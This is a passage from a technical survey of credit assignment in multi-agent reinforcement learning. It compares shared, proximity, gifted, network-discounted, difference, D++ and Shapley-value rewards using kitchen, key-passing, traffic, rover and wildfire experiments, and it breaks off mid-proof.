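In the *Cherokee* case, the steamer *Flag* got no share of a capture it had helped bring about. A rule that rewards only the agent at the scene of a success likewise denies credit to any agent that helped earlier or elsewhere. This is unfair, and in training it can also prevent the team from succeeding at all, because an agent that gets nothing for its part of a joint task may never learn that part.

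### The supplier behind the counter

The best evidence comes from the divided kitchen in which Urgun and Gungor moved credit between a cook and a supplier. The cook has the pots, and the supplier has the onions and dishes. Only a soup with three onions earns the delivery reward of 20 points, which the two agents split. Agents early in training almost never deliver one, and agents trained on the delivery reward alone scored nothing in any of five runs.

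The game therefore has built-in rewards for intermediate steps. A chef earns 3 points for putting an ingredient in a pot, 3 for picking up a dish when it is useful, and 5 for picking up a cooked soup. Each reward goes only to the chef that performs the action, so the supplier gets nothing for the onions it passes.

With these rewards, the pair averaged 0.4 points per episode from deliveries, or about one proper soup in 50 episodes. When Urgun and Gungor split every intermediate reward equally between the chefs, the average rose to 65.6, more than three soups per episode. The 95% interval for the difference is wide (41 to 92 points) because there were only five runs, but the score was higher with sharing in every run.

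Part of the cause was a bonus for worthless soups. Picking up a soup earns 5 points even if it can't be sold, and a chef can start cooking before the pot is full. In another five runs with the built-in rewards, the chefs delivered 407 soups over 150 test episodes, all of them worthless. Of these, 386 contained a single onion, so the supplier had not stopped passing onions entirely.

One-onion soups were attractive to the cook because three of these worthless soups earned as many points as one proper soup, and the first reward came sooner. Leaving out the dish bonus, a one-onion soup earned the cook 8 points, 3 for the onion and 5 for the pickup, so three earned 24. One proper soup also earned the cook 24, with 9 for the onions, 5 for the pickup and 10 for the cook's half of the delivery. If the chefs share the bonuses, three worthless soups earn each chef 12 points and one proper soup earns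 each 17. Sharing therefore gave the supplier a share of the onion bonuses and also made the cook's shortcut less rewarding, and the jump from 0.4 to 65.6 combines the two effects.

Urgun and Gungor then had a language model repair the reward. They gave the model measurements of how much a chef would gain from an action compared with standing still, including the 5-point gain from picking up a worthless soup. The table shows how the reward changed over two rounds, with one training run for each version.

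| Version of the reward | Points from deliveries | Worthless soups per episode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Built-in rewards | 2.0 | 2.60 |
| Penalties for worthless soups | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Shared credit for useful onions added | 110.7 | 0.13 |
| Soup-pickup reward corrected | 111.3 | 0.07 |
| Same correction, plus credit to the supplier for each valid soup | 128.7 | 0.27 |

With penalties alone, the chefs stopped making worthless soups but made no proper ones either. They began to deliver soups only once they shared the credit for onions. That version also added a small penalty for holding a dish too early, so the effect of sharing can't be isolated from the table.

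The control experiment that moved the supplier's 1.5 points per onion to the cook isolates the effect of how the credit is split. Urgun and Gungor ran it on the final reward in the table, kept every other term and fixed the rule before seeing any results. The program caps each chef's bonus at 8 points per step, so they scaled the transfer to stay under the cap, because exceeding it would have changed the team's total. Replaying all 120,000 steps of the final tests confirmed that the total was the same under both splits. With the points moved to the cook, the average return fell by 67.7 points, with an interval of 52.5 to 83.6, and useful ingredient placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode.

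Under the control, the supplier still received half the reward for every delivery and its credit for each valid soup, so it would have gained by passing onions to a competent cook. But those rewards came only after three onions, some cooking and a dish, whereas the 1.5 points of shared credit arrived as soon as the cook used an onion. The shared credit seems to have mattered mainly because it came early enough to learn from. Urgun and Gungor doubled the training time for several other rewards but not for the control, so the supplier might have learned its part with more training.

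Even a crude proximity reward could have worked in this kitchen. Every onion in the pot came from the supplier, so a rule that credits agents across the counter would reward the supplier for a real contribution. In the second kitchen Urgun and Gungor tested, each chef has its own ingredients, so the same rule would often reward a chef for work its partner did alone.

All these results come from two agents with separate rewards, and five runs are too few for fine comparisons. The repaired reward averaged 68 points in the runs for the control and 87 in those for the main comparison. The 87 is higher than the 65.6 from simply sharing the built-in rewards, but the interval for that difference includes zero. The evidence that the supplier needs a share is much stronger than the evidence that the repair method beats simple sharing.

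### A key left for someone else

Sharing the reward is not enough if an agent can't connect it with what it did. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2026) uses a game in which the recipient never sees the help it gets. Two agents move on a 4-by-4 grid with two locked doors and one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and if both doors are open, each agent earns another 1.0. To earn that additional reward, the first agent has to drop the key for the other after using it.

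Each agent sees only the nine cells around it, and an agent that finds the key can't tell whether anyone left it there. Malenfant and Richards call this a hidden gift. They modelled it on a practice of Indigenous nations of the North American plains, who left goods at effigies for whoever came by next.

An individual reward for opening doors would give an agent nothing for dropping the key. A proximity reward would reach that agent only if it happened to be near the second door at the right moment. The game's team reward avoids both problems because the agent receives the full reward wherever it is.

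Nine algorithms nevertheless ended up opening both doors less often than agents that moved at random, which did so in only a few percent of episodes. The nine were a plain policy gradient, COMA, VDN, QMIX, QTRAN, MAPPO and IPPO (two multi-agent versions of PPO), MAVEN (which explores more widely) and SAF (which lets agents communicate). Malenfant and Richards ran each one ten times, with 10,000 episodes in each of 32 parallel copies of the game.

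Agents trained with VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and MAVEN stopped dropping the key altogether and learned to hold it or avoid it. Agents trained with MAPPO and SAF opened their own doors but almost never gave up the key. COMA's failure is the most surprising, because it estimates how much each agent's action contributed. But dropping the key earns nothing until the partner has learned to use it, so an accurate estimate would give early drops no credit, much as it would discourage the weaker player in the football example.

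Malenfant and Richards tried giving agents several kinds of extra information. Telling agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not help. Telling them their own last action helped only the plain policy-gradient agents, which then did much better than random play, while COMA, MAPPO and QMIX still failed. In longer runs of 26,000 episodes, policy-gradient agents opened both doors in tens of percent of episodes. Agents given their last eight actions did about as well as those given only the last one, but shuffling the eight cut their success almost to zero. An agent seems to need a record of having dropped the key before it can learn that dropping it led to a reward.

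Results still varied a lot during training because the value of a gift depends on a partner whose behaviour keeps changing. Malenfant and Richards derived a correction to the policy update that accounts for this, then a simpler version in which each agent uses its own policy in place of its partner's. The simpler version gave the steadiest results. It requires information about which part of the reward is collective, which a designer can usually supply. LOLA, an older method that models how the partner learns, reached similar success in the end but much less steadily. Only the policy-gradient agents received the longer training, so some of the other algorithms might have improved with more time.

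Changing the reward also had large effects. Without the collective reward, agents never opened both doors. With only the collective reward, they opened both much less often than with both rewards, so the task needed a combination, as in the best mixes in Cleanup. Agents learned faster when they got an extra point for dropping the key after opening their own door, but a penalty for holding on to the key made them avoid it altogether. Directly rewarding the helpful act works well here, but the designer has to know which act is helpful.

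### Gifts between agents

Agents might know who helped them even when the designer doesn't. In *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lupu and Precup (2020) let agents reward one another in Harvest, a game where ten agents pick apples worth 1 point each. Apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby, so agents that pick greedily can strip an area for the rest of the episode. An agent can also tag another with a beam, which removes the tagged agent from the game for 25 steps.

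The researchers added an action that gives away 1 point, split equally among all the agents within range. In one version, the giver loses the point. In two others, the point comes from a separate budget and the giver loses nothing.

Without gifting, agents went through a slump from about episode 1,500 to episode 3,500, when they depleted the apples and earned little reward. Agents in the two budget versions did no better. When gifts were deducted from the giver's own reward, agents avoided most of the slump and reached their best performance nearly 2,000 episodes sooner.

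Lupu and Precup think much of this apparent success for generosity came from agents trying not to give. The training method made agents take random actions, so they sometimes gave points away by accident. They could avoid the loss by tagging whoever stood in front of them, which also left fewer agents to pick apples. There is some evidence that gifts encouraged restraint too. With both beams switched off, agents from the version in which the giver lost the points it gave continued to pick more sparingly for part of training. But in all three versions, agents eventually stopped giving almost entirely.

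These gifts were a poor way to reward a contributor because each gift was itself a proximity reward, with a share going to every agent within range. The agents also looked identical, so a giver couldn't tell an agent that had left apples to regrow from one that had just stripped a patch.

Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, base the size of a gift on estimated help instead. Each agent estimates its own future reward given what everyone just did. It then subtracts the average estimate over the actions a particular teammate could have taken, with the others' actions fixed. COMA makes the same comparison to credit an agent's own action, whereas here each agent uses it to value a teammate. The share of its reward that agent $i$ gives to agent $j$ is

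$$w_{ij} = \frac{Q_i(\text{actual actions}) - \text{average of } Q_i \text{ over } j\text{'s possible actions}}{(N-1)\,(\max Q_i - \min Q_i)}$$

where $Q_i$ is the estimate, $N$ is the number of agents, and the maximum and minimum are over $j$'s possible actions. Suppose there are three agents, and *i* expects 10 points after what *j* did, 7 on average, and between 4 and 10 depending on *j*'s choice. The share is then 3/(2 × 6), so *i* gives *j* a quarter of its reward. A negative result counts as zero. Whatever *i* gives, it loses, so the total stays the same.

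Under this rule, a teammate should get no credit for merely standing nearby, and a useful one can earn credit from anywhere. In practice, each agent has a limited view and must guess what its teammates see, so help given out of sight is harder to value. Kong and colleagues calculated that, in simple two-player games, agents using the rule would always cooperate in a stag hunt and would do so more than half the time in a prisoner's dilemma.

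### Sharing along a network

Another approach is to share rewards with neighbours on a network. Chu, Chinchali and Katti (2020), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked System Control*, trained traffic lights this way. Each agent's reward is a weighted sum of all the agents' rewards,

$$\tilde r_i = \sum_j \alpha^{d_{ij}}\, r_j$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between junctions $i$ and $j$ on the network and α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, a junction counts its own queues in full, the next junction's at half and those of the one after that at a quarter. With α at 0, each agent considers only its own junction, and with α at 1 the rule becomes a team reward. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale Traffic Signal Control* (2019) used a similar discount as a compromise between these extremes. Chu and colleagues found that a suitable α improved learning for agents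 that don't communicate.

Like proximity rewards, this rule assumes that nearby agents are the ones that matter, but the assumption has better support here. Chu and colleagues assume that one agent affects another only through the agents between them, which is a fair description of traffic, wireless networks and power grids. The rule also doesn't cause crowding, because a junction can't move to a busier area to collect more reward.

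A fixed discount still treats all equally distant neighbours alike. In *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent RL* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2021), each agent learns how much of its reward to pass to each neighbour. One policy sets the shares to raise the total reward of all agents, and another chooses the agent's actions to raise its own reward after sharing. Each agent's shares, including the one it keeps, add up to 1, which preserves budget balance.

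They tested this on traffic and on a game called Jungle, in which 20 agents look for food. An agent earns 1 point for eating and 2 for attacking another agent, and the victim loses 4. The traffic scores are the average number of red lights a vehicle waits for per junction, so lower is better.

| Task | No sharing | Fixed shares | Learned shares | Estimated limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jungle, reward per step | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
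| Traffic, 36 simulated junctions | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Traffic, 33 junctions in Shenzhen | 2.02 | 1.94 | 1.71 | 1.50 |

Fixed sharing with neighbours helped a little in two of the three tasks, but most of the improvement came from learning whom to share with and when. On the simulated network, most junctions shared more of their reward during the two rush hours, when one junction's queue is most likely to spill into the next.

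The proximity problem returns when agents can move, because they can choose their neighbours. In Jungle, an agent's neighbours are the three agents closest to it. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) used a 12-agent version of Harvest, where an agent's neighbours are all the agents in its 7-by-7 area of view. In the paper's method, an agent that is doing at least as well as it expected reports its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with the gap between that reward and its own average reward. The better-off agent then loses reward equal to the largest gap, and the worse-off neighbour gains reward equal to its own gap.

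In a prisoner's dilemma, this method swaps the two players' payoffs whenever one betrays the other, which removes the reason to betray. It also keeps working when all the rewards are rescaled, whereas a rival method with a fixed gift of 1 point mostly failed. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that it relies on honest reports.

The method's formula also wrongly treats an idle agent's low reward as a sign that the agent has been exploited. Suppose an agent picks an apple worth 1 point beside three idle neighbours that have earned nothing. The picker's reward drops to 0 and each neighbour gains a point, so the group receives 3 points for one apple. This matters less in Harvest, where leaving apples alone helps everyone, but in a task that needs work, the method would reward agents for idling beside a productive one.

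Sharing only with direct neighbours can also miss a contributor further away. If only the driver earns a reward in the earlier chain of loader, packer and driver, Yi and colleagues' sharing rule can give some of it to the packer. The packer cannot pass any of that on to the loader, because agents share only what they earn directly. A spatial discount of 0.5 would give the loader, two steps away, a quarter of the driver's reward. Le and Ta's dependence graph would not reduce the reward for distance.

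## Paying each agent for the difference it made

A difference reward is the team's result minus the result it would have had without the agent. It could credit the loader in full, because it doesn't depend on distance. A proximity reward also depends on what the team achieved, but it goes to every agent near a success, including those the team didn't need. If three agents surround a prey that any two of them could have caught, all three receive a proximity reward. Their difference rewards are zero, because the team would have caught the prey without any one of them.

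Write *G* for the team's result, as before. The difference reward of agent *i* is

$$D_i = G(\text{all}) - G(\text{without } i)$$

Now let agent *i* change its behaviour while everyone else carries on as before. The second term describes a team that *i* is not in, so it stays the same:

$$\text{change in } D_i = \text{change in } G(\text{all}) - 0$$

Any action that raises the agent's own reward therefore raises the team's result by the same amount, so the two are perfectly aligned. Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues (2016) express the same step with derivatives in *Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions*.

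The subtraction also improves learnability. In the earlier example with 400 agents and a team reward, the other agents' random choices hid the effect of one agent's correction. If an absent agent counts as a wrong choice, the difference reward is 1/400 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the other 399 do, so each agent can find its right action in two trials.

### Agents the team could spare

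The table applies the rule to the three agents and two sites.

| Agents at A | Agents at B | Team's result | Reward for each agent at A | Reward for each agent at B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0 | 12 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 1 | 15 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | – | 0 |

When all three agents are at A, each receives 0, because the other two would collect the 12 points without it. An agent that moves to B receives 3, so one has a reason to move, and the team's total rises to 15. Under both the full and the divided proximity reward, all three stayed at A.

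The two agents left at A still receive 0 each, although A produced 12 points. This is correct at the margin, since either one could leave without lowering the team's total. The reward measures how much one agent's choice matters when the others' choices stay fixed, not how much of the 12 points each agent deserves. The rewards also lack budget balance, meaning they don't add up to the team's total. The team produces 15 points, but the agents receive 3 between them, or 12 if one agent is at A and two are at B.

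A reward of zero gives a spare agent little to learn from. Either agent at A would also receive 0 at B, so it has no reason to stay, and if both left at once, the team's score would fall from 15 to 3. Random exploration partly solves this. If one of them moves to B in a tenth of the episodes, the other receives 12 in those episodes for staying, so staying earns an average of 1.2 points per episode, compared with 0 for leaving.

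Agents that learn at the same time can also overreact. With all three at A, each can discover that B is worth 3, but if they all move there, the team's reward drops from 12 to 3. The derivation above doesn't rule this out because it covers only one agent changing at a time. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2022) found in *Difference rewards policy gradients* that the advantage of difference rewards shrank as they added agents to a small grid. They suggest a similar cause, that each agent headed for the landmark furthest from the whole team, which left another landmark uncovered.

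A spare agent can be valuable as a backup. Suppose again that each agent fails independently with some probability. With two agents already at A, a third receives 12 there if it succeeds and the other two fail, and nothing otherwise. At a failure rate of 20%, this averages 0.38 points, against 2.4 for going to B. At 70%, it averages 1.76, against 0.9. The averages are equal at 50%, and above that rate the third agent is also worth more to the team as a backup. The difference reward therefore sends the third agent to the right place on average at every failure rate, which neither proximity reward did.

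This works only if agents fail during training. In a simulator where nothing breaks, a backup always receives 0. Even with failures, the reward may be too rare to learn from. If there were no site B and agents failed 10% of the time, the third agent at A would change the outcome in about one episode in 110. A designer could make failures more common in training, but that would also make backups look more valuable than they are.

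### Tasks that need several agents at once

A tightly coupled task yields nothing unless several agents act on it together. Suppose a site is worth 10 and needs two agents. An agent that arrives alone receives a difference reward of 0, because the team gets nothing with or without it. Once a second agent arrives, each receives 10, because the team would lose all 10 if either left. Both rewards are correct, but the first agent can't learn from its reward of 0 that it has found a valuable site.

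Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer explain in *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems* why this makes learning slow. Several agents would have to take the right action by chance at the same time before any of them received a reward. If each agent independently has a 1% chance of being at the site at a given moment, two agents will be there together about once in 10,000 moments, and six agents once in a trillion.

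Rahmattalabi, Chung and Tumer (2016), in *D++*, proposed adding imagined partners. Instead of removing the agent, the program adds *n* copies of it and measures how much the team's result would rise:

$$D^{++}_i(n) = \frac{G(\text{all, plus } n \text{ copies of } i) - G(\text{all})}{n}$$

Adding one copy of the lone agent would complete the pair, so the agent receives (10 − 0)/1 = 10. If the site needed six agents, the program would have to add five copies, and the agent would receive 10/5 = 2. Dividing by the number of copies makes the reward larger when fewer partners are missing, so each agent would receive 3.3 with three agents at that site and 10 with five.

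Zerbel and Tumer describe the procedure in *The Power of Suggestion*. The program calculates the ordinary difference reward, then the D++ reward with the largest number of copies. If the D++ reward is no higher, the agent keeps its ordinary difference reward. This happens once enough real agents are at the site, because further copies add nothing. If the D++ reward is higher, the program adds copies one at a time until the reward rises, then gives the agent that reward.

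Imagined partners partly bring back presence credit. A lone agent at the two-agent site receives 10 although the team gains nothing, and it could keep collecting that reward even if no partner ever came. Suppose one agent waits at each of two such sites. Each receives 10, and each would still receive 10 if one joined the other, but the team would then gain 10 instead of nothing. Neither agent has a reason to move, so the reward loses the perfect alignment of the ordinary version. It still improves on a proximity reward by giving nothing to a third agent at a site that needs only two.

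In tests by Zerbel and Tumer, six simulated rovers had time to visit only one of two sites, worth 10 and 4, and each site needed all six. Teams trained on the team reward or the ordinary difference reward failed in all 30 runs. Teams trained with D++, which uses imagined partners, sometimes succeeded but usually split up between the two sites.

The rovers had an incentive to join up at the richer site. If we ignore distances, a rover at the poorer site in an even split receives 4/3, or about 1.3 points, and would receive 10/2, or 5 points, at the richer one. The rovers may have split up anyway because each still received some reward for going to the wrong site, or because the training method kept pairing each rover with different teammates, so the number of partners it found at a site varied.

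Zerbel and Tumer improved on this with a supervisor that decides where imagined partners appear. The supervisor supplies partners that can complete the task at the site it favours, and partners that do nothing at the other. In a version with three rovers and sites that needed all three, every team learned to go to the site worth 10 when the supervisor favoured it, and 83% of teams went to the site worth 4 when the supervisor favoured that one. Imagined partners can therefore attract agents to a site even when the team would do better elsewhere, much as a badly placed proximity reward would.

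Copies are also the wrong partners in a mixed team. If a site needs one rover of each of three types, three rovers of the same type achieve nothing there. Dixit and colleagues let each agent learn which types to imagine. An agent starts with an estimate of how likely each type is to be useful, tracks which imagined partners have produced a reward, and picks those types more often.

Rovers in the mixed teams failed to coordinate when trained on the team reward or standard D++. Choosing the imagined partners' types at random worked fairly well, and learning which types to choose improved team performance by over 40% compared with random choice. The advantage held with up to 15 types, whereas the performance of standard D++ fell almost to zero beyond nine. However, agents that started with a strong but mistaken belief about which types were useful did not correct it. The method also requires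 agents to know which types exist.

A designer can avoid imagined partners by making the task easier at first. *Curriculum Learning for Tightly Coupled Multiagent Systems*, by Rockefeller, Mannion and Tumer, changes the map size and the number of agents each task needs in stages during training, and reports that this makes scarce rewards less of a problem. An agent then receives a reward only for tasks that real teammates helped to complete.

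### What the subtraction costs

The designer first has to decide what "without the agent" means. Deleting an agent makes sense for rovers, but removing the lights from a junction changes the traffic network itself. The usual alternative is to replace the agent's action with a fixed default.

For a single decision, the default changes the level of the reward but not the ranking of the agent's options. In the example with A and B, suppose the default is going to B. With all three agents at A, an agent receives 12 − 15 = −3 for staying and 15 − 15 = 0 for moving to B. The gap is still 3 points, as it was when the agent received 0 for staying and 3 for moving. But a default can add noise if its value depends heavily on what the teammates are doing. Castellini and colleagues avoid choosing a default by subtracting the average result over all the actions the agent might have taken, weighted by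 how likely it was to take each.

Longer tasks raise a more serious problem. The method that takes the least computation calculates a separate difference reward at every step by replacing only the agent's current action. Suppose one agent opens a gate, and at the next step its teammates collect 10 points behind the gate, regardless of what the opener does at that step. The opener receives 0 at the first step because the team earns nothing then, and 0 at the second because its current action doesn't change the team's score. These rewards therefore give the opener no reason to open the gate, even though the team needed it to.

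To avoid this, the program would have to rerun the whole episode without the agent. The opener would then receive 10, and the perfect alignment shown above would hold for the whole episode.

Published guarantees for the step-by-step version are weaker than they look. Castellini and colleagues offer a proof that, if every agent sees the full state of the environment, subtracting these averages leaves the average policy update the same as under the team reward. They acknowledge that the result fails when agents see only part of the state, because an agent's later observations depend on its earlier actions. The gate shows that the same problem arises even when every agent sees everything, because later states also depend on earlier actions.

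Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014) use a different argument to reach a similar conclusion in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They note that difference rewards must change the equilibria in some tasks, because only potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve them.

Rerunning anything requires a simulator that can be reset to an earlier moment, plus one extra simulation for each agent. If the task involves chance, the program must also repeat the same random events. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, measured the effect of not repeating them in a simulated wildfire. An agent's credit was the amount of burning that its latest firefighting action prevented in one step. When the two runs had different random events, the variance of the credit was 934 times larger than when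 they had the same ones, and 47% of the samples were below zero, although the true credit can't be negative.

### Estimating what would have happened

A real-world team can't repeat its day without one member, so much of the research tries to estimate what the result would have been. Colby and colleagues designed a method for agents with very little information. Each agent knows only its own situation, its own action and the team's result, which the system broadcasts to everyone. It learns to predict the team's result from its situation and action. Its reward is the actual result minus the result it predicts for a fixed default.

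In a test with 10 rovers and 10 sites, this approximation reached 88% of the performance of the exact difference reward and did 23% better than the team reward. With 100 of each, those figures were 79% and 49%. Colby and colleagues also checked the agents' predictions in a million random situations. The predictions matched the true direction of change in the team's result in 94% of cases with 10 rovers and 78% with 100.

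These results are encouraging but a little puzzling. The subtracted prediction is for a fixed default, so it doesn't vary with what the teammates did on that occasion, and the noise from their actions should remain in the reward. When Castellini and colleagues tested a method of this kind, it did worse than more exact difference rewards on a rover task. It did well on a pursuit task, but so did agents trained on the plain team reward.

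COMA estimates the missing result with the central critic described earlier. Written as a formula, its credit for an action is

$$A_i = Q(\text{actual actions}) - \sum_{c} \pi_i(c)\, Q(\text{actual actions, but } i \text{ does } c)$$

where *Q* is the critic's prediction and $\pi_i(c)$ is the probability that agent *i* chooses action *c*. The subtracted sum is COMA's counterfactual baseline. Suppose two agents are at A and the third chooses between A and B with equal probability. The correct predictions are 15 for B and 12 for A, with an average of 13.5, so the agent gets a credit of 1.5 for B and −1.5 for A.

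COMA's critic predicts the return through the end of the episode, so the method can in principle credit the agent that opened the gate. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the method to teams with several goals, giving each agent separate credit for each goal.

This approach is sensitive to prediction errors because credit is a small difference between large predictions. If the critic's prediction is 10% too low for B and 10% too high for A, it predicts 13.5 and 13.2, and the gap between them shrinks from 3 points to 0.3. The critic also has little data for predicting the results of actions the agent seldom takes. Its training target keeps changing too, because the return depends on the policies of agents that are still learning.

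Dr.Reinforce, the algorithm of Castellini and colleagues, needs no critic because it applies the difference to the reward at each step. If the designer knows the formula for the team's reward, the algorithm uses it directly. Otherwise it trains a network to predict the immediate reward. This is easier than predicting the return, because the reward for a given situation and set of actions stays the same while the agents learn.

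Castellini and colleagues tested teams of three, five and eight agents on a 10-by-10 grid, with 30 runs of each method. In the rover task, where the team had to spread out over a set of landmarks, both versions of Dr.Reinforce beat all the other methods. The version with the learned reward network generally matched the one given the formula. COMA's critic made much larger prediction errors than the reward network.

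The other task was to keep a randomly moving prey in sight. COMA did very badly, worse than a simpler method with an ordinary central critic. But learners trained on the team reward came close to Dr.Reinforce, so better credit added little. Castellini and colleagues explain that each predator could help by reaching the prey and staying with it, which took little coordination. Neither task tested whether Dr.Reinforce would miss delayed contributions, such as opening the gate.

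### Adding hints about where to go

An agent far from every site receives no difference reward, because its actions don't yet affect the result. Devlin and colleagues therefore added potential-based shaping to each agent's difference reward.

In their first test, 100 agents chose between five sections of a beach, each most pleasant with seven people on it. Five sections of seven hold only 35 agents, so the best plan is to sacrifice one section by sending all the extra agents there. The shaping score assigned each agent to a section in roughly this pattern. Agents with the shaping score settled on a good policy 23.8 times faster than agents with the difference reward alone, but the designers had built most of the answer into the score.

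The second test used a much weaker hint. Four agents started near the centre of a grid and had to observe four sites near the corners. The score rose with distance from the centre. On a 100-by-100 grid, adding the hint to the difference reward raised the team's performance by 196%.

On that grid, a closeness reward also beat the difference reward when neither had a hint, but the difference reward did better when both had one. In the simulations with thirty rovers, a reward similar to the closeness reward did worst when the sites were in new places each time. The closeness reward probably did better on the grid because four agents heading for four separated corners seldom get in each other's way, so following its clear signal does the team little harm.

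A bad hint can worsen the final result, as happened when Devlin and colleagues encouraged agents to join slightly overcrowded sections of the beach. They also tested a safer combination that gives agents the team reward and uses the result without the agent as the shaping score. This preserves the equilibria of the original task and needs no knowledge of where agents should go. It consistently beat the team reward alone.

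### Recent comparisons with the team reward

Moghaddasi's wildfire experiment is the clearest recent comparison, because three of its four versions differ only in the reward. Eight agents (four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft) fight a randomly spreading fire on a 64-by-64 grid. All four versions use MAPPO. The team reward gives every agent the full penalty for new burning. The local reward credits each agent for every cell it treats on or next to the fire, even if a teammate treats the same cell. The difference reward credits each agent only for the burning that its own treatment prevents in that step. The fourth version assigns credit with a critic like COMA's.

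Moghaddasi trained eight teams with each version and tested them on 30 new fires. The burn score measures how much of the map burned and for how long, so lower is better. In a second test, ground crews had to carry and refill their water, and they could clear firebreaks outwards from burned ground.

| Version | Burn score, standard rules | Burn score, changed rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COMA-style critic | 27.0% | – |
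| Team reward | 26.6% | 21.2% |
| Local reward near the fire | 24.7% | 17.5% |
| Difference reward | 20.9% | 11.3% |

The difference reward beat both the team reward and the local reward in all eight pairs of runs, under both sets of rules. The local reward resembles a proximity reward, except that an agent must act to receive it. Under the standard rules, the local reward beat the team reward in every pair, so even crude individual feedback was useful here. But it also rewarded duplicate work and treatments that saved nothing in that step.

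The difference reward has the weakness that the gate revealed. A firebreak may stop the fire several steps after a crew clears it, but the crew receives nothing for that. A version that looks several steps ahead might do better still, but Moghaddasi has not yet tested one.

Half the policies trained with the critic got stuck at extreme settings where they could no longer change. Removing the limit that caused this gave a burn score of 27.3%, which was no improvement. To check the credit itself, Moghaddasi took four of the critics and replayed each possible action to the end of the fire many times. The critics explained more than 90% of the variation in the team's return, but the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 42 times larger than the credit measured by replay.

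The size of the credit alone might do no harm, because MAPPO rescales credit before using it. More worryingly, each critic ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft. Untrained critics of the same design did the same. The replays were too noisy to establish the correct ranking for each agent. Still, a designer can't assume that a critic assigns credit correctly just because it predicts the team's return accurately.

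Methods that don't rerun the simulation can also do better than a team reward. In *TAR²*, Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025) trained a model to divide a single reward at the end of an episode among the agents and the steps that led to it. The shares add up to the original reward, so the method keeps budget balance. In three simulated football tasks, also with MAPPO, it did better than giving the whole team one reward at the end, and it matched or beat giving rewards at every step.

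In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), the team reward did slightly better than rewarding each agent for the difference it made. Removing one language model's output to measure that difference also gave the model that wrote the final report a kind of input it had not been trained on.

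## Dividing the whole reward: Shapley values and mechanism design

Difference rewards rarely add up to what the team produced. When two agents are at site A and one is at site B, the rewards total 3, but the team produces 15. At the site worth 10 that requires two agents, they total 20. This mismatch does no harm in training. But if the rewards are real money, or if agents with different owners trade them, somebody has to decide who keeps the spare 12 in the first case and supply the extra 10 in the second.

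Giving out more reward than the team produces can also keep a losing project going. Suppose each agent at the two-agent site spends 8 to be there and receives a reward of 10. Neither gains by leaving, because it would give up 10 to save 8, but together they spend 16 on a result of 10. Budget balance rules this out, because if the rewards add up to the result and every agent receives more than it spends, the team must be producing more than it spends.

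These are questions for mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people produce a good result. Tumer and Agogino note that difference rewards resemble two of its classic tools, Vickrey tolls and the Groves mechanism, which make people bear the effects of their choices on others. But as Marden and Roughgarden point out in *Generalized Efficiency Bounds In Distributed Resource Allocation*, mechanism design is mainly about getting people to reveal private preferences, such as how much a bidder would pay. The designer of a team of programs doesn't have that problem, having chosen what the programs prefer. The work on how to divide a reward so that agents settle on a good arrangement does carry over to training.

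### The Shapley value

The Shapley value divides a team's whole result according to what each agent adds. Imagine that the agents join the team one at a time in a random order, and each receives the amount by which the result rises when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is the average of that amount over all possible orders. For a team $N$ of $n$ agents, it is

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

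where $v(S)$ is what the group $S$ would produce without the others. The fraction is the share of orders in which the members of $S$, and nobody else, arrive before agent $i$.

At the two-agent site, the first agent to arrive adds nothing and the second adds 10. Each agent is second in half the arrival orders, so each receives 5.

An agent that was only present receives nothing. If the success rates in the earlier record of 100 episodes are accurate, agent *i* adds 0 and agent *j* adds 0.80, whichever arrives first, so their Shapley values are 0 and 0.80.

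In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proved that this is the only division that meets four conditions, which Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) set out in *It Pays to Brag?*:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole result, which is budget balance.
- Nullity: an agent that adds nothing to any group receives nothing.
- Symmetry: two agents that add the same amount to every group receive the same share.
- Additivity: if the team does two jobs, an agent's share of the combined result is the sum of its shares of each.

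Doron-Arad and Mossel find additivity the hardest to defend, because the value of one job may depend on another.

Under this rule, whichever of the three agents at site A arrives first adds 12 and the other two add nothing, so each receives 4. This is the same as dividing the 12 points equally, which kept all three agents at A because an agent that moves to B receives only 3. A division can therefore meet all four conditions and still cause crowding.

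### How much the team can lose

The usual measure of this kind of loss is the price of anarchy, which Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009) define in *Worst-case Equilibria* as the ratio between the worst equilibrium and the best possible result. An equilibrium here is an arrangement in which no agent can gain by changing only its own action. With three agents and two sites, equal division has one equilibrium, all three at A, so the ratio is 12/15, or 80%. (Some papers turn the fraction upside down, so that a guarantee of 50% becomes a price of anarchy of 2.)

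For a large class of games, the ratio is never below 50%. Gairing (2010), in *Covering Games*, credits the theorem to Vetta. It needs diminishing returns and two conditions on the payments, which are that they never add up to more than the team's result and that each agent receives at least what it adds to the result. The proof is short:

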